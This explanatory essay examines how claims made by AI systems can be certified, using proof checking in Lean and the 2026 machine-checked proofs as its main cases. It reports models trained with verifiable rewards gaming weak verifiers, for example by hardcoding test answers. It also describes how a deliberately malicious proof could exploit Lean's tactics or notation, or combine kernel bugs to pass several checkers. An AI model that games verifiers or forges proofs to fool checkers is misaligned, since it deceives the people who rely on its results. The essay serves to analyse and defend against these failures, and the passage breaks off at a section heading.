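# Certifying claims made by AI systems: what can be proved, what can be evidenced, and what cannot be warranted

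## What does it mean to certify a claim made by an AI?

Certifying a claim made by an AI system means supplying a record that lets other people check the reasons for the claim without trusting the system. This has become a practical problem because AI systems now write proofs, factual reports, scientific findings and legal arguments faster than people can check them, and someone who has to rely on them usually cannot redo the work. Mathematicians, software engineers, statisticians and lawyers already have methods for accepting a conclusion from a source they have no particular reason to trust. These methods differ considerably in what they establish, and comparing them requires defining some terms.

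### Claims, truth, warrant and confidence

An output is whatever text, code or data an AI returns. A claim is a statement from that output that is definite enough for someone to support or refute. For example, a chatbot asked about a blood-pressure drug may say, among paragraphs of advice and hedging, that the drug lowers blood pressure in adults and that doctors regard it well. A checker can test the first statement, but the second would need rewriting before anyone could name the evidence that would count against it. Certification therefore applies to the claims that somebody has picked out of an output, and that selection can go wrong. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, argues that AI systems should make flat assertions on high-stakes public matters only when they can present a checkable certificate, but his scheme presupposes that something has already identified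 the claim.

A warrant for a claim is a checkable reason to assert it that is sufficient by a stated standard. A warranted claim is not necessarily true, because truth depends on how things are, while a warrant depends on what reasons someone can show. A lucky guess is true but has no warrant. If a careful trial favours a useless drug by chance, the claim that the drug works is warranted but false.

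Jülich gives a fictional case in which the warrant for a claim changes while its truth does not. A citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption when he awarded oil leases. The declared standard requires, among other things, that the payments to him reached $500,000. Early records put their value between $300,000 and $800,000, which is too wide a range to show whether they did. Then a congressional committee releases subpoenaed documents that narrow the range to $760,000 to $840,000, above the threshold. The secretary's conduct has not changed, but the evidence has. Warrant therefore holds only as of a given date, and a later document can remove it. It also depends on a standard that somebody chose and could have set differently, much as courts require more proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment.

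The American philosopher John Dewey used "warranted assertibility" in place of both "truth" and "knowledge", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019). For certification, it is safer to keep truth separate from warranted assertibility, because otherwise we could not describe a certificate that met every requirement but turned out to support a false claim.

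Confidence also differs from certification. A model may attach "95%" to a statement, and the figure may be well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the statements given that figure are true. This is useful information about those statements as a group, but it gives someone who doubts a particular statement nothing to inspect. Jülich accepts that statistical guarantees can form part of a certificate, provided that the rules state what follows from them.

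### The parts of an argument

The usual names for the parts of a claim's support come from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, author of *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains them through Toulmin's own example, the claim that Harry is a British subject. The grounds, which Toulmin first called data, are the facts offered in support of the claim, here that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that connects the grounds to the claim, here that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The backing is the reason to accept that rule, in this case the nationality statutes. Because the rule only holds generally, the claim needs a qualifier, "presumably". The rebuttal lists the circumstances that would defeat the claim, for instance that Harry's parents were aliens or that he has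 become an American.

In Toulmin's narrow sense, a warrant is the rule by which a claim follows from its grounds. Hitchcock (2002) argues in *Toulmin's Warrants* that this rule is not a premise. It is general, so a rule about people born in Bermuda would apply equally to Jane or George if they had been born there. From here on, "warrant" means all the checkable support for a claim, including the grounds, the rule, its backing, and any qualifiers and exceptions. The narrow sense still matters when reading AI output, because the rule is the part that tends to be missing. Jülich points out that an explanation can cite authentic and relevant sources without showing that they justify the conclusion.

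### Two reasons to believe an AI

*Automation and Validation*, a blog post about checking AI output, points out that an AI that produces correct work 90% of the time could be very valuable to anyone who can identify the other 10%. The AI's track record supports trust in the system, and therefore a moderate degree of belief in each answer, but it does not identify which answers are wrong. A certificate supports a single claim, and would support it equally well if a rival company or a random number generator had produced it.

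People constantly and reasonably rely on track records, such as those of thermometers and pharmacists. But a track record is informative only to the extent that the new question resembles the old ones and the system has not changed, and AI developers replace their models often. A track record also gives someone who disagrees with a claim nothing to dispute, which is the problem Jülich emphasizes most. He grants that reliability may contribute to belief, but he wants to see the grounds for the particular claim, because a journalist or an expert can be held accountable afterwards through correction, liability and reputation, while there may be nobody to hold accountable for a chatbot's verdict.

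This argument applies to high-stakes public questions, and demanding certificates for recipes would be excessive. It also depends on someone looking at the certificate. Jülich himself cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues on political search queries, in which people who saw source citations and similar prompts to check were not significantly more willing to check.

### Finding and checking

Certificates are practical because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Take the claim that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Searching for those numbers by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes twenty-two failed attempts before 83 gives 8,051 = 83 × 97. Someone who is given 83 and 97 only has to multiply them. The check is the same whether the pair came from trial division, a guess, or noticing that 8,051 is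 90² − 7² and hence (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). For well-chosen numbers of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in any practical time.

The pair of numbers is a certificate, which is a record that lets a third party check the warrant for a claim without trusting the AI that made it. The checker is the program, person or institution that accepts or rejects the certificate. Here it is a three-step procedure that confirms both numbers are greater than 1, multiplies them, and compares the product with 8,051.

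**Soundness** means that a checker does not accept false claims, or does so only with a stated small probability. The procedure above is sound because no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to a prime. Without its first step it would be unsound, because it would accept the pair 1 and 8,053 as evidence that 8,053, a prime, is composite. Weaker tests can also accept false claims. For example, the product of 83 and 97 must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, but a test of the last digit would also accept the miscopied figure 8,501. Such consistency checks are often easy to run but, as *Automation and Validation* points out, they are necessary but not sufficient.

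A certification procedure is **complete** for a kind of claim if every true claim of that kind has a certificate the checker will accept. Every composite number has a pair of factors that are both greater than 1, so checking a pair by multiplication is complete for claims that a number is composite. Completeness guarantees only that a certificate exists, and finding it may be infeasible. A failed certificate does not refute the claim. The product of 83 and 89 is not 8,051, but that does not settle whether 8,051 is composite. Showing that 8,053 is prime requires a different kind of certificate, because one multiplication cannot rule out every possible pair of factors. Jülich's proposal has the same asymmetry, since a system that can establish neither a claim nor its denial must return "Undetermined" and may not treat the lack of a yes as a no.

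**Scope** is the set of objects, conditions, periods and assumptions for which a claim is certified. The pair 83 and 97 establishes one property of one number, but not that 83 and 97 are themselves prime, although they are. Scope causes more trouble outside arithmetic. *Automation and Validation* describes formally verified collision-avoidance software that its writer looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software came with a guarantee for objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, which is not how real drones fly.

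The **trusted base** is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean what people take it to mean. For the factoring check, it includes the multiplication routine, the hardware and whoever copied the number down. The reason for having a certificate is that it keeps the AI out of the trusted base.

Computer scientists have built ordinary software on this principle since the 1990s. A certifying algorithm returns, along with each answer, a witness that proves the answer is correct for that input. For example, a program might decide whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Its witness for "yes" is such a colouring, and its witness for "no" is a closed loop with an odd number of links. A wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the checker also misses the flaw in the witness. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how the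 developers of a software library adopted the idea around 1995 and reimplemented all their algorithms.

The checker could have a bug too. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) addressed this by using verification tools to prove checkers correct. They could do so because a checker is usually much simpler than the algorithm it checks, whose implementation the automatic tools of the time could not verify. In the same way, a small program can check proofs too long for anyone to read. One example, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the AI model Claude and encoded in roughly 17 million lines of code.

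### Three kinds of claim

Most of what people want to know from an AI does not come with evidence as easy to check as a pair of factors, which a reader only has to multiply. How close the evidence can come to that standard depends on the kind of claim.

A formal claim is about mathematical objects or programs and can be stated and proved in a logic. A proof of "this program sorts every list" would start from the program's text and the rules of its programming language, and would cover every possible list, not just those tested. An empirical claim is about the world, and its support depends on observation. Evidence for "this drug lowers blood pressure" would be measurements showing that people who took the drug ended up with lower pressure than comparable people who did not. A legal claim is about what the law is or how it applies to given facts. Support for "this contract is void" requires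 established facts about the contract and a rule, in force at the relevant place and time, that makes such a contract void.

The three sentences look alike, and a language model can write all of them equally easily. Toulmin saw a similar likeness in arguments between people. In the examples that Verheij takes from him, the rules "a whale will be a mammal", "a Bermudan will be a Briton" and "a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim" have the same form, but the first is backed by taxonomy, the second by statutes and the third by survey statistics. Toulmin concluded that standards of good argument vary from field to field, and he thought mathematics a thoroughly unrepresentative model for the rest. If he was right, it would be a mistake to expect medical or legal claims to be provable in the way that the product of 83 and 97 is, or to dismiss the support they do have because it isn't that kind of proof.

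A single claim often has parts of different kinds. Software can verify every calculation in a drug trial, but that doesn't show whether the nurses wrote down the right readings.

### Why treat the AI as a possibly misleading source?

A good certificate must remain valid even if the system that produced it was trying to deceive. One can impose this requirement without believing that any AI has that aim.

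One reason is that AI systems can make false claims fluently. *Automation and Validation* describes their results as "plausible by construction, though not always correct". People who are out of their depth often sound unsure, but a language model states its mistakes in the same assured prose as everything else. Jülich cites a study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so polish may sometimes be a sign of inaccuracy.

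The other reason is how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the verifier gives high scores to bad answers, training makes those more likely too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that called for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, tended instead to list the label of each train. These lists passed a verifier that checked only whether the labels were correct. Helff and colleagues did not find this shortcut in models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4.5, and they interpret it as exploitation of the verifier rather than a failure to understand the task.

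*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates the problem with a toy task. A model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given table, and the verifier checks only the last pair. The verifier is complete, because it never rejects a correct answer, but it is badly unsound, because an answer with five wrong pairs and a correct last one earns the same reward as a perfect answer. Testing the sorting program has the same weakness. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) explains that a verifier that runs only the visible tests can reward code that does not do the intended job. A program with the answers to ten test lists written into it would pass all ten tests and could fail on the next list. As a remedy, the paper proposes attacking the verifier itself with awkward inputs before any training starts.

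This particularly weakens track records as evidence. If training has shaped a system to pass a certain check, the system will have an excellent record on that check, however it behaves elsewhere.

In the theory of interactive proofs, a verifier questions a prover it does not trust, and soundness must by definition hold against every prover, including one that knows the verifier's weaknesses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with a bound on average error over some distribution of tasks, which can look reassuring even when a system concentrates on the few cases where the check fails. The Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues require soundness against every prover and use an average only to measure how often the model convinces the verifier. A poor model therefore gives its user fewer certified answers, but not more false ones.

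The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, but people make mistakes when they check an AI's answer. Wherever a person does the checking, their attention is therefore part of the trusted base. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a fallible reviewer and treats the risk that the reviewer accepts a false claim separately from how often the reviewer accepts true ones.

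## What does a machine-checked proof establish, and what must still be trusted?

Until recently, people checked nearly all proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on the proof and then said they were 99% sure of it. Hales decided to have a computer check every step. He announced the project in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014.

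Software that checks proofs is called a proof assistant. Most of the AI-written proofs now in dispute use Lean, which the Brazilian computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created while at Microsoft. Translating a proof into a form that a proof assistant can check used to take years, as it did for Hales with earlier software, but AI has made it much faster. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalls that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and that AI then did the work in 11 days.

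### From tactics to the kernel

In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is therefore a function that takes a pair and swaps its members. Lean's notation for this function is the proof term `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, where `h` is the pair supplied and `h.2` is its second member. The checker confirms that `h.2` proves Q and `h.1` proves P, so the new pair proves "Q and P". It would reject the term if the new pair were `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, because that pair has a proof of P where a proof of Q is required.

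Long proofs are tedious to write this way, so mathematicians and AI systems mostly write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify both sides" or "argue by induction on n". A large program called the elaborator runs the tactics and assembles the proof term. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term against the fixed rules of Lean's logic. A bug in a tactic or a mistake by an AI will normally produce a term that does not fit the statement, and the kernel will reject it. As in the factoring of 8,051, finding the proof is separate from checking it, but the certificate here may run to billions of bytes.

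Besides its rules, Lean has three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics routinely uses. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection known not to be empty. The third lets mathematicians merge things that count as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one number.

When the kernel accepts a proof, it has confirmed that the statement follows from these axioms and the definitions the statement uses. That is a very strong warrant for a formal claim, but the method is not complete in the sense defined earlier. Gödel showed that any consistent system of this kind has arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor refute.

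### Lean's ladder of checks

The kernel is only one part of a large program, and a proof may come from someone who wants to bypass the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. As a precaution, it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It describes four checks, each guarding against more than the one before.

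The simplest check in Lean is a pair of blue ticks, which the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks rule out an unfinished proof of that theorem and an accidental bug in a tactic, but relying on them means trusting every imported library. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a theorem can get its ticks while depending on an unproved lemma in another file.

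The command `#print axioms` closes this gap by listing every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, neither the theorem's proof nor any theorem it relies on uses `sorry`. Any other entry is an added assumption, and the theorem can be trusted only as far as that assumption. This check exposed a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by showing an extra axiom. A reader who judged the supposed proof by its conclusion would have noticed nothing wrong, because the theorem is true (Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s).

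The listing also shows when a proof uses native evaluation, where compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This is faster, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, and the outside checkers cannot verify such a proof.

Both checks assume that Lean itself still works correctly, but a determined attacker could change how it behaves. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and tactics can run arbitrary code while Lean builds a file. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), the instructions for checking one set of Lean proofs, warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or the project "can spoil verification, destroy files, etc." The small kernel then offers little protection, because the code around it controls what reaches the kernel and what the user sees.

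A tool called lean4checker deals with part of this problem. It reads the proofs that Lean stored on disk during the build and rechecks them with the kernel. This exposes a tactic that added a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check, as well as some bugs in how Lean keeps those records. But lean4checker does not check the format of the stored files, and it runs after the build, when hostile code may already have taken over the machine. It also cannot detect whether an imported library has changed the meaning of the notation, so that a line that reads like Fermat's theorem states something else.

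The Lean manual's "gold standard" for checking a proof is a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep code from reaching the rest of the machine, and exports the result as data. Outside the sandbox, it validates the data, replays the proof through Lean's kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator's code, the sandbox, and whoever wrote the statement.

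The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator only for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. But if its own definition of a potentially malicious proof covers every unreviewed AI proof, anyone who relies on one without reading it would seem to need comparator routinely.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians had to apply these checks to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that none of them could read. According to the hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a four-page note and a Lean proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the proof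 has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and that Alpöge admits it uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint announcement, quoted in Mint (2026), in which they "hereby certify" that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems on which most Lean mathematics depends.

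Eight days before the release, Buzzard wrote on his blog that anyone shown a proof "verified in Lean" should ask whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Xataka applies these four questions to this case, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that the joint statement covers the same points.

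Alpöge proved a statement that others had written. Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the hypothesis, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They wrote it before any such proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make this one easier. ASCII.jp reports that two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the definition. Whether a formal definition captures what mathematicians mean is a separate question, but this one had at least been public for over a year.

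Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. The log records that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file exactly, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Everyone was therefore examining the same file, and nothing downloaded during the build or specific to one computer had contributed to it.

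To guard against flaws in Lean, the communities ran several checkers on an export of the proof. The export contains the proof terms as data and none of the source code, so hostile code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have run. nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 modules, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of computation steps. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

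The communities issued their certificate before every check had finished. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Lean's official kernel was still checking the complete export on 22 November, and an end-to-end check was also running. The official kernel had already accepted every module separately, so these runs guarded against fairly unlikely problems. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything odd was approximately zero.

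The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann Hypothesis. The theorems in Sutherland's log also include a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes zeta, but they do not cover similar conjectures about wider families. In the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge also expected the method to settle the Extended Riemann Hypothesis in time. That expectation may well be right, but nothing in the export supports it.

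The certificate also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians usually learn that by reading a proof to check it, but this proof was checked in about a day and they have barely begun to understand it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains the methods to other mathematicians.

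### The Clay Institute's different standard

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must have accepted it. Passing a kernel's check is not one of the requirements. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), which sets out these rules, reports that the institute's website still marked the problem "Unsolved" on 22 November.

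Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has since moved the Riemann hypothesis to a list of "Active problems", but this summary needs some caution because it also credits the proof to Michael Atiyah. According to the same report, the institute's rules normally require publication in a refereed mathematics journal of international standing, but its board can accept something less on the recommendation of its scientific advisers. This exception could matter for a proof that exists as a code library.

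The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He also said "we haven't decided" whether to pay (The Week, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

The institute never set out to certify derivations alone. Waiting two years for general acceptance made sense when the main danger was an error that referees had missed, and a machine check reduces that danger more than another two years of reading would. But the wait also gives mathematicians time to absorb the ideas, and a machine check doesn't make that faster. The institute can decide whether the prize should depend on this second purpose, but its decision doesn't affect whether the theorem is proved.

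### When the checkers are wrong

Kernels are small, but they are still software and can have bugs. The worst bug would let a kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition. In the logic these systems use, everything follows from a falsehood, so a single such proof could be used to "prove" any theorem. In March 2026 a search found seven proofs of False in Rocq, a long-established proof assistant formerly called Coq. Mathematicians had relied on Rocq for decades without, as far as anyone knows, proving false theorems in it by accident, so years of honest use are weak evidence that a deliberate search will find no proof of False.

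The usual safeguard against kernel bugs is to check a proof with several kernels. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This reasoning is convincing for accidental errors. If, for illustration, three checkers each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only one in a billion.

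A case from July 2026 involving the Collatz conjecture shows the weakness in this argument. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17 and, after a dozen more steps, 1. A purported disproof passed two checkers because it triggered a different, unrelated bug in each, so checkers can accept the same invalid proof without sharing a fault.

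Accidents of that kind should be very rare, but an AI could also search for faults deliberately. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finding a usable fault in any given checker. If the chances are independent and it can combine the faults in one proof, it defeats all three checkers about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Getting that figure below 1% would take 44 checkers. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the value of another checker depends on who produces the proofs. A second kernel that makes honest mistakes a thousand times less likely to get through may only slightly hinder a capable attacker.

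This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because combining faults is harder than finding them. A step that one checker wrongly accepts must also get past all the others, so each new kernel makes the attacker's task harder as well as longer. The Collatz case shows only that this difficulty can sometimes be overcome, and it involved two checkers, fewer than the Riemann proof had to pass.

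Formally verified checkers offer a better reply. According to Mint, the joint statement on the Riemann proof names two, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Alkassar and colleagues had used the same approach for much simpler checkers in 2013. Adding kernels only makes a shared failure less likely, but a soundness proof, if it holds, covers every possible input, including those that an AI might construct after a year of searching.

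Even when a proof checker has itself been proved correct, some kernel had to accept that proof, and a fault in that kernel could in principle have let through a false guarantee. The checker also runs as compiled code on a real processor, and the guarantee is only as good as its formal statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts a falsehood must therefore assume something that the logic itself does not supply. Few mathematicians worry about that assumption, but it belongs in the trusted base.

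Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right for the derivation, but it leaves out that the programs all rely on Lean's logic and on the same statement for comparison. Two of the programs are verified checkers, so a fault in the derivation would also have to get past a guarantee meant to exclude it. The remaining doubt seems far smaller than the doubt about any long proof that only people have read.

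The plausibility of a proof's conclusion helps less in judging the proof than one might expect. Most mathematicians believe both the Collatz conjecture and the Riemann Hypothesis, so a disproof of Collatz was bound to attract suspicion, but a false proof of Riemann would not have attracted the same suspicion. An AI trying to pass off a bad proof would do best to choose a theorem that everyone already expects to be true. Checks therefore matter more for expected results than for surprising ones, though people are probably more sceptical of the surprising ones.

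If someone finds a bug in one of these kernels, anyone with the exported file can recheck the certificate with a repaired checker. At the recorded speeds, this would take minutes. Nobody can similarly rerun a referee's four years of reading after discovering that he tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake.

### Proved and unproved results in one release

A machine check certifies one theorem at a time, which is easy to forget when an AI company publishes hundreds of results together. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, puts the number at 719.) Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

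The warning is proper, but it leaves readers to work out which claims have been proved. The same model wrote all the manuscripts, so a reader who has seen the kernel accept several of its theorems will naturally have more confidence in the next one, although this track record does not prove the results in an unformalised manuscript. Even when a paper includes a Lean proof, the kernel checks only the formal theorem. No proof assistant checks whether the introduction overstates that theorem or whether the theorem is new.

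A release like this would be much safer to use if each manuscript gave the exact formal theorem, the axioms it depends on and the checkers that accepted it, and marked every other result as unproved. Otherwise later work will mix proved results with unproved ones. A mathematician may write a valid Lean proof that assumes an unformalised result. If they entered the result as an axiom, the axiom listing will include it. If they wrote it into the theorem as a condition ("if this result holds, then..."), the listing will show only the three standard axioms, and the reader has to notice the condition in the statement.

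Formal libraries also depend on their definitions being right. Mehta reports that the company Axiom Math has used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a reference work of some 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The kernel can ensure that the theorems in such a library follow from its definitions, but anyone who later uses those definitions to prove a theorem also relies on the agents having defined the right things. The Riemann proof avoided this problem in its final statement, where a wrong definition would matter most, by using only definitions that were already in Mathlib.

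The manuscripts came from the same model as OpenAI's best-known mathematical claim, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that the company announced in September 2026. The problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven, concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, the result is that under certain conditions the speed of a three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. The Lean proof has hundreds of thousands of lines. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the community ran it through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed.

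People have nevertheless not verified it with the same confidence as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann release, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. Checking OpenAI's version with more kernels would not help much, because hardly anyone disputes the derivation. Mathematicians are still arguing about whether the theorem OpenAI proved answers the question the Clay Institute asked.

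## Does the proved statement say what people take it to say?

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, reports that OpenAI took the Navier–Stokes statement it proved from that collection and changed only details such as imports and notation. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them would count as a solution. OpenAI's theorem establishes two, both of which let an outside force act on the fluid. A formal statement can therefore follow the official text closely while mathematicians still disagree about whether the official problem is the one they cared about.

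A specification is a formal statement of the property to be proved. A proof checker can check a proof against its specification, but it can't check whether the specification matches what people had in mind, because nobody has written that down in a form a program could use. If somebody did write it down formally, people would still have to ask whether the new version matched what they had in mind.

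### Labels, notation and definitions

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have a Lean proof, gives examples of valid code that misleads. A user can define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5, and the code will compile because a false statement can still be well-formed. A user can also name a complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, whatever it means. Lean also lets users override its standard notation. If a file redefines powers so that xⁿ is always 1, the line that normally expresses Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ, means only that 1 + 1 is not 1, and the proof is immediate.

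The kernel works correctly in all these cases. Comparator would catch a switched definition, but Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, points out that such tools need a trusted party to write the statement. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, which many people have an interest in stating correctly. Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, thought it much harder for an ordinary lemma in a preprint. Even with an honest and cooperative author, the average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem is the one in the paper. The Lean community therefore requires a Lean expert to confirm any statement not already in Mathlib.

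Checking the statements is still far less work than checking the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, describes a set of results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The document runs to 249 pages, but an accompanying file lists twelve main theorems, with the exact name, location and axioms of each. A reader checking the translation therefore has twelve statements to read, though this may take more reading than it sounds because each statement depends on definitions that depend on other definitions. The file listed the statements as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human expert had yet approved them.

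### How a translation goes wrong

Most mistakes are less dramatic than a redefined power. Mathematicians leave out conditions that their readers will infer, but a Lean statement has to include them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) gives the example of a published theorem that bounds a positive probability above by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number attached to the problem. If ℓ is 1, then log ℓ is 0, and the theorem would make a positive number at most zero. It needs the condition ℓ ≥ 2, which the original paper doesn't state. Such omissions are common in AI output too. In the *MathlibLemma* (2026) audit of machine-generated lemmas, missing hypotheses or dependencies accounted for 25 of the 31 failures.

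Lean's conventions cause other errors. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked an AI to translate into Lean the statement that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The AI's version is false, although it looks like a word-for-word translation. The set containing only the zero matrix is closed under products and, by Mathlib's convention, under inverses, but it does not contain the identity. In the textbook, all the matrices were implicitly invertible. Three human reviewers graded the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

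The opposite mistake is to assume too much. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, no object satisfies them all, and the theorem holds whatever its conclusion is. "Every number that is both less than 0 and greater than 1 is a prime" is true because no such number exists. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a test problem whose mistranslated hypotheses could not all hold, which allowed a trivial proof.

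A mismatch between a formal statement and its source is dangerous for certification when the statement is weaker than the intended claim, because a valid proof of it could pass for a proof of something stronger. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements, at least 14 of which did not match their sources. Three of these were weaker than intended. Another seven differed slightly but were at least as hard to prove as the intended claims. The other four were unprovable, so they could waste effort but nobody would obtain a certificate for them.

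A condition added to a statement by mistake is harmless if the proof doesn't use it. The collection's version of problem 124 on a standard list of Paul Erdős's problems originally included such a condition. An AI system called Aristotle proved that version without using the condition, so the proof also established the intended result.

Sometimes the original statement is flawed. Several attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 led the maintainers of the original list to reword the question, because it needed hypotheses that nobody had written down. A formal translation that departed from the published text was closer to what mathematicians wanted than a literal one would have been. Judging fidelity therefore partly means judging what the problem was meant to ask, which helps to explain why competent reviewers disagree.

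### How often are translations faithful?

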